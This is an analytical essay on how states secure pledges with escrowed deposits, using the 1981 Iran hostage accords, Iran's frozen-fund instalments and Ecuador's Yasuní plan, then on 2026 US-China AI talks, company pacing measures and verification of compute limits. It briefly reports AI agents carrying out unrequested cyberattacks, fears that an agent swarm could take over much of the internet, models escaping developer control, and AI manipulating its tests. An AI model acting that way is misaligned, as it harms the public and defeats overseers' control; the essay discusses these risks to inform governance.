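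1. The United States moves Iranian gold, securities and cash into an escrow account in the name of Algeria's central bank. The two governments chose the Bank of England to hold it.
2. Once the account contains $7.955 billion, Algeria's central bank notifies both governments, and Iran must let the 52 hostages leave immediately.
3. The Algerian government certifies that they have safely left Iran.
4. Algeria's central bank tells the Bank of England to pay out the money.

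Until Algeria certified the departure, either side could cancel on 72 hours' notice, and the money would return to the United States. But if Washington cancelled and the hostages left within those 72 hours, the payments would still go ahead. Washington therefore couldn't avoid paying by cancelling as the plane took off, and Iran couldn't collect while keeping the hostages. Of the bargains between states covered so far, this one is closest to the footbridge contract.

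The transfer nearly failed for clerical reasons. Mark Feldman, a State Department lawyer who drafted part of the accords, recalls in ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022) that some coded telex messages did not go through properly, and banks hesitated to move billions of dollars without them. At about 2 a.m. on his last day in office, Carter was on the phone with a lawyer at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Iran kept the hostages' plane on the ground until Carter's term ended at noon.

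Much of the money never went to Iran. The declaration and the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) give these amounts:

| Where the money had been | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed and American banks abroad | $3.667 billion | Repaying bank loans to Iran |
| The same | $1.418 billion | Kept in escrow for disputed bank debts |
| The same | $2.870 billion | Iran, immediately |
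| American banks at home, moved in August 1981 | $1.000 billion | A security account for legal claims |
| The same | $1.038 billion | Iran |

Several unusual conditions made this possible. The funds already belonged to Iran, so the United States gave up leverage without spending its own money. Iran had to do one visible thing on one day, and Algeria only had to confirm whether 52 people had left the country. Time magazine wrote that Iran would probably trust the Bank of England because the bank had loudly protested the original freeze.

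The accords also contain an American pledge not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, politically or militarily. That pledge had no end date and no deposit behind it, and it's hard to say what sum could have secured it.

### The account behind the claims tribunal

The security account paid Americans who won claims against Iran at a new tribunal in The Hague. Iran had to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award. In 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry said that the tribunal had resolved about 4,700 private American claims in its first 20 years, awarding more than $2.5 billion (Daily Sabah, 2016).

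Iran replenished the account for years, then stopped. In November 1992 several large awards reduced the balance to about $254 million. Iran argued that this balance would cover any remaining awards, and that no state had ever had to give such a guarantee in international litigation. In 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had been in breach since late 1992, but it declined to order payment because it expected Iran to comply. Iran still hadn't complied when the tribunal issued *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), although it said it had paid every award to American nationals.

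So the money already in the account did its job, while Iran's duty to add more turned out to be an ordinary promise.

Drafters should also say who gets any surplus. The $3.667 billion was more than the loans required, and by March 1986 the New York Fed held a surplus of $485 million, including interest. The accords did not mention a surplus. The United States wanted to negotiate over it, but the tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986) found that the United States could not keep the money indefinitely and had to return it.

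### Iran's frozen money in instalments

Under the interim nuclear deal of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% and limited enrichment to 5% for six months. In return it got, among other things, access to $4.2 billion of its own frozen money. An American official quoted in Aaj English TV's *Iran to get first $550 mn of blocked funds in February* said the first payment would be $550 million, with others following every 34 days and the last on day 180.

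American sanctions, rather than a neutral custodian, determined when Iran could reach the money. The payment schedule limited what either side could lose. If Iran had quit after the first payment, it would have kept $550 million and given up $3.65 billion. If Washington had stopped paying, Iran would have lost about a month of enrichment. Holding the final instalment until the last day also gave Iran a reason to comply to the end.

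According to an Iranian official cited in Rajabova (2014), *Iran to receive next tranche of frozen funds*, Iran had received four of its eight instalments by April 2014. When the talks ran over, the governments extended the deal twice and scheduled more payments, so Iran always had another payment to lose. ISNA's *Iran says received all installments of frozen money* (2015) reports that Iran received about $7 billion in the first two phases and $4.9 billion in the third, which was paid in seven instalments.

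After their memorandum of June 2026, Iran and the United States again disagreed about who should act first. Iran's Mehr news agency said that Washington would release $24 billion over 60 days, half of it before negotiations began. An American official called the arrangement a "pay-for-performance deal" and said Iran would get nothing until it acted (ANI, *US Releases $12B Iranian Assets in Peace Deal*, 2026). A week later, Iran announced an agreement to release $12 billion, which Washington had not confirmed (The National, *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion*, 2026). At the end of June, Iran's president said that half of the $12 billion, which was frozen in Qatar, would soon be released (Dunya News, *Iran to receive $6 billion in frozen Qatari funds under US agreement*, 2026).

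### Ecuador's oil

In 2007 President Rafael Correa told the UN General Assembly that Ecuador would leave 846 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of its reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. In exchange he asked the rest of the world for at least $3.6 billion, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador*. This was roughly half of what Ecuador expected to earn by drilling.

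In August 2010 UNDP, the UN's development agency, began running a trust fund for the contributions. When a contribution arrived, UNDP notified Ecuador, which had 30 days to issue a Yasuní Guarantee Certificate for the same amount in dollars. The holder could claim the money back if Ecuador drilled. Donors who gave less than $50,000 got no certificate, according to Ecuador Times' *The Government will reimburse Yasuni taxpayers exceeding $ 50,000* (2013).

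Ecuador had hoped to raise at least $100 million by the end of 2011, but the fund's capital account had received only $6.5 million by the end of 2012 (UNDP 2013). When Correa cancelled the plan in August 2013, the international fund and a smaller national one had together collected $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the target. Amazon Watch counts another $116 million in pledges that donors had not paid. The fundraising campaign had spent $7.3 million.

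Correa blamed foreign governments, while the economist Joan Martínez Alier, in REDD-Monitor's *Ecuador plans to drill for oil in the Yasuni National Park* (2013), blamed Correa for undermining the plan from within since 2009. Both could be right, since donors who doubted Correa had good reason to wait.

Larger donors could get their money back, so custody wasn't the main problem. But the certificates protected a donor only if Ecuador drilled, not if other governments benefited from the unburned oil without paying. Norway's later condition on the tropical forest fund, that sponsor countries together raise at least $10 billion, addresses this directly.

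The certificates would also have been weaker if the plan had succeeded. The fund was supposed to invest the money in renewable energy in Ecuador, so any refund would have had to come from a government that defaulted on some of its foreign debt in 2008. Even a full refund might not have stopped the drilling, because Ecuador could have returned the donors' $3.6 billion and kept oil worth about $7.2 billion. To deter drilling, Ecuador would have had to risk something of its own.

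### Deposits that a state can lose

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a cheater gets 5 a period instead of 3, a gain of 2. If nobody notices for three periods, it gains 6, so a deposit has to exceed 6 to make cheating unprofitable. If the cheater has only a 50% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit has to exceed 12.

A deposit can be much smaller if the other side also stops cooperating in response to cheating. At d = 0.9, that threat alone deters cheating with a lag of up to six periods, but not seven. At seven, cheating is worth only about 0.87 more than complying in present value. The cheater loses its deposit seven periods later, when each unit is worth 0.48 today, so a deposit of 2 is enough, compared with more than 14 under the simple rule. This suggests using deposits to strengthen a pledge that nearly holds already.

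Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, propose a procedure in which every state pays a deposit to a neutral institution before any of them acts. If any state declines to pay, the institution returns all the deposits and the agreement does not take effect. If all pay, each state gets its deposit back only after it has done its share.

Suppose ten countries agree to cut 10 units of pollution each. Each unit costs 5 to the country that cuts it and is worth 1 to each of the ten. If everyone cuts, each country ends up 50 better off (100 − 50). A country that cheats while the others cut gets 90, which is 40 more. If it loses a deposit of 41 for cheating, it gets only 49, so it does better to cut. A country that refuses to pay the deposit ends the deal and gets nothing.

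In this example, a country never does worse by paying the deposit than by refusing, but it gains nothing by paying if it expects two others to refuse. Once the institution charges even a small fee, the only stable outcomes are that everyone pays or nobody does. The refundable footbridge contract had the same weakness.

Jon Hovi and co-authors proposed a similar system for a climate treaty, in which each country pays a deposit when it ratifies and adds to it every year. Taking money from the deposit as a penalty doesn't require the offender's cooperation, unlike Kyoto's deduction of future allowances.

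Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested refundable deposits in the laboratory. Groups came close to the best possible result when an agreement could form only if everyone joined. Deposits worked less well, and sometimes did harm, when an agreement could form with only some of the players. This is a serious limitation because a treaty that requires every state to join gives each one a veto.

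### The size of the deposit and who judges it

Canada would have had to deposit more than C$14 billion to make missing its Kyoto target unprofitable, on top of paying for its emissions cuts. Gerber and Wichardt suggest making the cuts in stages. In the ten-country example, a single round ties up 91 for each country (50 for the cuts and 41 for the deposit). With five rounds of 2 units, each country needs a deposit of just over 8, which it can reuse, so it never has more than a little over 58 tied up or spent.

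Walsh and Whalley (2012) also doubted that governments could raise the cash after the financial crisis and suggested that they might deposit technological state secrets instead, though a custodian can't fully return a secret once its staff have read it.

The incentive to break a pledge can also grow to exceed the deposit. Oil prices roughly quadrupled between Canada's ratification and its exit, so a deposit based on the early price would have been far too small. A treaty could require states to top up their deposits, but Iran's record after 1992 shows that such a requirement can be weak.

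Someone also has to decide when a state forfeits its deposit. Gerber and Wichardt put the burden of proof on the depositor, so the institution only has to refuse to return the money. This is reasonable for emissions, which countries already report. But a state can't prove it has no hidden missiles, and an honest state may lose its deposit through error. If the chance of that is 5% each year, a $14 billion deposit costs an honest state an expected $700 million a year.

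Under Walsh and Whalley's scheme, the compliant countries share a forfeited deposit. In the ten-country example, each of the other nine would get about 4.6 whenever they found a breach. This would give them a motive to find one, so they would make poor judges. Sending the money to a neutral cause would remove that motive, but the members as a group would lose the whole deposit, and by Guzman's reasoning they would be less willing to sign.

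### Custodians after the freeze of Russia's reserves

Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others blocked Russia's central bank from using about $300 billion of its reserves, nearly half the total. Much of it was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. In 2024 the G7 governments agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from the income on the frozen reserves.

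Governments have long worried that a freeze would frighten other depositors. Feldman recalls that in 1979 the US Treasury at first pretended it had frozen Iran's money for financial reasons, apparently because the treasury secretary feared that Saudi Arabia and others would withdraw theirs. After 2022 central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year for three years, about double their usual pace in the previous decade. Gold in a country's own vault is safe from a foreign freeze, but inflation and rising gold prices also made it attractive, so the 2022 freeze explains only part of the buying.

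The freeze of Russia's reserves shows that a custodian obeys the government where it operates. Even Switzerland, where Iran had received its first instalment in 2014 according to The Jordan Times, joined the freeze. A rival of the West would now be unlikely to leave a large deposit in London, and few Western governments would accept one held in Moscow or Beijing. The freeze doesn't show that a custodian would break the terms of a treaty deposit, because Russia had put its reserves abroad for its own convenience, with no agreement on when it could lose access to them, and the governments that froze them were responding to an invasion.

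A treaty could give the custodian legal protection, as Algeria requested for its central bank in a diplomatic note to the Netherlands published on Overheid.nl. It could also split each deposit among banks in several countries so that no single government could seize all of it. Two rivals could hold each other's deposits, but the first to cheat might also seize the other's.

Freezing a state's assets also makes deals like the one in 1981 possible. Russia's frozen reserves could serve as a deposit in a peace settlement, and the governments holding them could release a share each time Russia carried out a step. Russia would have to trust those governments to release the money, as Iran did in 2014.

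### Pledges that suit a deposit

A deposit works best for an act that is brief and easy to see, such as freeing prisoners, shipping out uranium or handing over equipment. It can also secure debts, as the claims account did, because a tribunal can name the amount owed. Emissions targets are harder to secure, but a deposit could plausibly work because the gain from cheating is mostly money and the accounts can be settled every year.

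Deposits are a poor way to secure promises not to build a weapon. Cheating can stay hidden for years, and a government that expects a decisive military advantage won't care much about losing a few billion dollars. A deposit could still secure a narrower duty in the treaty, such as admitting inspectors. It might have stopped a government that found inspections a nuisance from refusing them, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Russia in 2022, which was already losing access to $300 billion.

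## What governments and companies have offered on AI restraint

Governments have so far promised very little restraint on frontier AI, so deposits and the other devices have little to secure. As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents, and a few companies have slowed themselves down. No government appears to have offered to hold back if another does.

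### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first ones in September, alongside trade negotiations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Xi then came to Washington, and each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

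| | White House, September 25 | Chinese government, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese version kept "AI" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump uses the new term for AI in general. A later administration could read it as covering only systems far more capable than people, and decide that ordinary failures don't need reporting.

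Neither text contains a condition, a definition of an incident, or a request that either country build or release anything more slowly. Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

A government can easily avoid a vague duty to report, and it has good reasons to. Admitting that a model has escaped its developers' control is embarrassing and may reveal what those developers are building. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed terms that would close some of these gaps. It wanted the November talks to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report. With those terms, the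 channel would contain an obligation that a state could be caught breaking.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan judges that it is not arms control, because it would not restrain either country's AI work or change the balance between them, and it has no verification or enforcement. That seems right, and it also explains why the two governments could agree so quickly, since they give nothing up and so don't have to trust each other much.

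Some analysts think the talks should stay narrow. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, while excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. Excluding those topics makes the talks less likely to collapse, but it removes much of what the United States could offer in return for Chinese restraint.

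### What happened in November

Nine days before the US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced one result, an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two different descriptions he gave of it, one that humans should always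 be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

A missile-defense system that picks its own targets and fires within seconds would break the first promise but probably not the second. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

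It is less clear whether the promised November exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI, which the governments could count as the exchange. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, and a November 24 commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still carried a caption that described the next round as due in November. Abiri proposed that the round cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

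### Appeals and declarations

Other governments have gone no further. On November 9 France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The pledge sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, two of the largest developers.

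Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The request sets a deadline but commits nobody, and Trump had rejected global rules four days earlier.

### What Anthropic did alone

Companies have made more concrete offers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

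The plan has three steps, and only the first depends on Anthropic alone:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

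Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei called on governments to require the same of its rivals, and he says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has advocated similar steps across the industry. The second step needs government help because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

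*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, describes unilateral measures that go further than Anthropic's earlier ones. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused public releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei also called for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limiting how fast AI may improve itself.

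Anthropic gives something up by taking these measures, so they are better evidence of intent than a signature on a declaration. Their direct effect is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors have made no matching promise.

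Amodei still opposes a pause. He calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a kind of conditional pledge, but the condition is Anthropic's own opinion, so nobody outside the company can tell when it is met.

### Safety policies that loosen when rivals do

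OpenAI has also held back on its own. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after it fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

But company policies have also included conditions that let a company relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar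 clause, because Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small once a rival had gone ahead. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

These clauses resemble the escalator in the 1930 naval treaty, which let one navy build more when an outsider did. They protect a careful company from being the only one held back by caution. But loosening can spread, because if one company relaxes its safeguards to match a reckless rival, a third can cite both to justify relaxing its own. The naval powers at least had to explain their plans to each other. OpenAI had to tell the public under its 2025 policy, but no competitor had a right to object.

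| Offer | Kind | Whose action it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Consultative | Neither side has to restrain itself |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Joint statement with undefined terms | No stated condition |
| Paris Call | Voluntary promises | Each signatory decides what is "appropriate" |
| Anthropic's evaluators, delay and release limits | Unilateral | Anthropic |
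| OpenAI's shelved model | Unilateral | OpenAI |
| Amodei's second and third steps | Proposals that need partners | Other companies and governments |
| OpenAI's 2025 safeguard clause | Conditional permission to loosen | A rival that releases a riskier system |

### What blocks a mutual pledge

American officials mostly talk about keeping the US lead in AI. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Lonergan), and in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing that lead. Bessent calls the lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. The week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

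The size of a country's lead also limits how much it can slow down alone. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, measured in progress at full speed. If they work at three-quarters speed for a year while China doesn't slow, their lead falls to five months. At half speed, it falls to two. If China matches them, the lead stays at eight months' worth of work however slowly both go. In this invented example, an American government that cares about its lead could accept a mutual slowdown that it couldn't risk alone.

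China would see the same bargain differently, because an equal slowdown would keep it eight months behind. Its latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Amodei's version would require even more of China, since it pairs coordination on safety with continued export controls, and he wants to slow down while keeping the American lead. China would probably find this hard to accept. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is far enough behind does better to race even when the leader pauses. In laboratory work by Helland and colleagues, conditional promises raised contributions only when the leader did not gain disproportionately.

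The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* makes a related objection to building the rules among democracies first. A weapon designed with AI threatens people in every country, and a system that excludes large parts of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy. A small group can move faster, though, and the Montreal Protocol began with far fewer members than it has now. But Montreal's founders did not need outsiders to lag behind them.

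Even with acceptable terms, each side would have to know what the other's laboratories were doing. Amodei says governments must take "the challenges of verifying compliance" seriously, and his embedded evaluators are partly an answer. They might show that an American company is keeping its word, but China would still have to believe their reports. China has offered nothing equivalent in its own laboratories. The September agreement doesn't address verification.

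### The case against slowing down

Sceptics of a pause have a reasonable argument about timing. Amodei himself thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that period could not deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree, and studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. He believes current models have changed this. If so, the argument for a slowdown depends on whether safety researchers can make good use of an extra year, and a government could reasonably ask for a plan before agreeing to slow down.

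Delay also harms people. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent just 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 600,000 more deaths. A 0.0075 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would save the same number of lives on average. Supporters of a slowdown think a year of careful work could easily reduce the risk by that much.

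The most important objection to these pledges is that slowing down might not reduce the risk at all, because if only careful developers hold back, careless ones may reach dangerous capabilities first. This is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause, but a much weaker one against a mutual slowdown if each side can see that the other has slowed.

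## Which devices could carry over to AI restraint

To see whether a rival had slowed down, a government would first need a promise that it could check. The AI Futures Project, which estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay, has drafted some. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four limits that the US government could place on American companies and later extend abroad:

1. Companies use all their computing power ("compute") to run existing models for customers, so they have none left for training new ones.
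2. Companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
3. Companies can use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Outside assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government caps the risk, perhaps at 1% a month.

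The project would start with American rules. It estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. Washington could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China sped up. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, also favors regulating at home first and then inviting China to match.

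The project considers the fourth limit the best, if assessors can do it well. But Gan (2026) tested similar rules in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a model where only the leading country slows down and a rival six months behind keeps racing. When both raced, the chance of a catastrophe was 80%. Giving 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety cut it to 41%. A risk limit raised it to 97%, and a rule about older models raised it to 87%, because both slow the leader late, when AI is most dangerous, and let the careless rival catch up. Gan's inputs describe an imagined scenario, so the ranking matters more than the percentages. The compute shares also suit a conditional pledge better because an auditor can check them.

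Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. Wagman, who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, doubts that they will soon agree on censorship, surveillance or military AI. But neither gains from losing control of AI or from AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. They could choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or getting better at manipulating its tests. If the signs showed that dangers were developing faster than safeguards, both would slow or stop specified kinds of development. Wagman accepts that verification will be imperfect, and wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that complying makes sense.

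That seems the right standard, but a phrase like "sharp movement toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities" is as vague as the EU's "comparable" efforts. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also favors an if-then rule, with thresholds that would push companies to move resources away from risky kinds of automated research. The two approaches could be combined, with measured warning signs triggering the pledge and compute shares defining what each side must then do.

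Here is how well each device would work for such a pledge:

| Device | What governments would pledge | What the other side could observe | Likeliest failure | Carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | To declare large data centers and admit inspectors | Large sites, most chips, some staff | Hidden sites and better algorithms | Well for large training runs, badly for research |
| Domestic law | A limit that lapses on a certified foreign breach | The law and the certificate | A political or mistaken certificate | Partly |
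| Matched suspension | To keep the limit while the rival does | Public notices of suspension | Nobody believes the threat to race | Partly |
| Withheld trade or chips | To keep trading while the rival complies | Shipments and tariffs | The rival retaliates or does without | Partly |
| Staging | Reports, then evaluators, then limits | Whether each step happened | The early steps reveal little | Well |
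| Payment for results | To release benefits after verified restraint | The result and the release | Chips given as a reward help a later breach | Partly |
| Deposits | To forfeit money or data centers for cheating | The deposit | The prize for cheating is bigger | Badly |

### Finding the chips

Most verification proposals focus on compute. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used to train frontier AI has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and large projects are detectable. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

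New chips are the easiest to track because only a few companies can produce them. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered site, and a secret factory for frontier AI chips isn't feasible today. Chips that already exist when an agreement starts would be harder to track.

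The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. That would be enough for 100 secret data centers with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has located about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites.

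Size matters a great deal when looking for a site from above. Researchers measure it in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip:

| Size | Power | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on an oddly small building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Very little, since hospitals and hotels have similar chillers |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-meter container |

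A program that looked for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records could help because data centers draw power steadily day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. A government hiding a site would also be unlikely to share its records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

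A small hidden site might not get far, at least at first. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A secret project with 1% of a full program's compute would then work at a tenth of the speed, and need five years to make the progress a full program makes in six months.

### Better algorithms and the people who write them

Satellites will become less useful for verifying limits on AI training as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model halved every year, a job that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 after three years, close to the smallest site that satellites reliably find. A fixed limit on chips would therefore allow increasingly dangerous AI each year, and a falling limit would be harder to enforce.

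Checking the research itself is harder still. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster that small. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale. Inspectors could also review the training code at large declared sites and reject undisclosed methods. This would keep secret discoveries off those sites, but developers could still use them on hidden clusters.

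Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best tools against secret projects. The people who can advance frontier AI probably number in the tens of thousands, so a secret team would have to recruit from a fairly small group. An American program pays people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, and asylum for a whistleblower's family.

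*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that governments could set up whistleblower programs in less than a year. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, warns that rewarding whistleblowers might look like paying citizens to turn against their own countries.

There is some reason to expect people to speak up, since more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter this summer asking Washington to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. It's much harder to know how many people in a secret military laboratory would do so, in either country. There may also be fewer people to ask, because AI systems are taking over AI research. Once they can do all of it, a secret project will need compute but hardly any experts, and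 Scher calls unknown data centers the most difficult problem.

### Checking declared data centers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its compute. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. All six are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

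The technical checks resemble an audit. A developer declares which models it trained, on what data and with what code. Inspectors check that the declared work accounts for all of the site's compute, and rerun parts of it to see whether they get the same result. If a site could have done 100 units of work and the developer declares 70, it has to explain the other 30.

Developers would be reluctant to show a rival their models. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on a small computing cluster that both sides have secured, which would take in confidential data and release little more than a verdict. This resembles the abandoned American and Russian project to measure warheads. In 2025, most of the equipment for the AI checks didn't exist or was untested.

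According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states could verify some rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that could be added quickly to existing sites. Chinese researchers have begun to contribute too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a team with members from both countries, argues that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two can cooperate.

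Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will target the weakest part of the system. Excellent checks on declared chips would therefore add little if hiding chips stayed easy. Governments should probably spend more on intelligence and chip tracking than the many clever ideas for monitoring declared sites would suggest.

### A breach found in one month or in six

The earlier test for a detection lag of L periods, d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), can show how quickly governments need to find a breach. This illustration uses one-month periods and a d of 0.95. It also treats the payoffs in Gan's example, which cover a whole pause, as monthly payoffs: 3.2 for cheating (T), 2.5 for restraint (R) and 1.0 for racing (P). If a caught cheater drops straight back to 1.0, the right side of the test is 0.7 / 2.2, or 0.32. The pledge holds at a lag of one month, where d^L is 0.95, and at six months, where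 it is 0.74.

But a cheater keeps whatever it learned. Suppose each undetected month of secret work adds 0.3 to what the cheater gets every month after discovery:

| | Found after one month | Found after six months |
|---|---|---|
| d^L | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Monthly payoff after discovery | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| (T − R) / (T − P) | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| Result | The pledge holds | The pledge fails |

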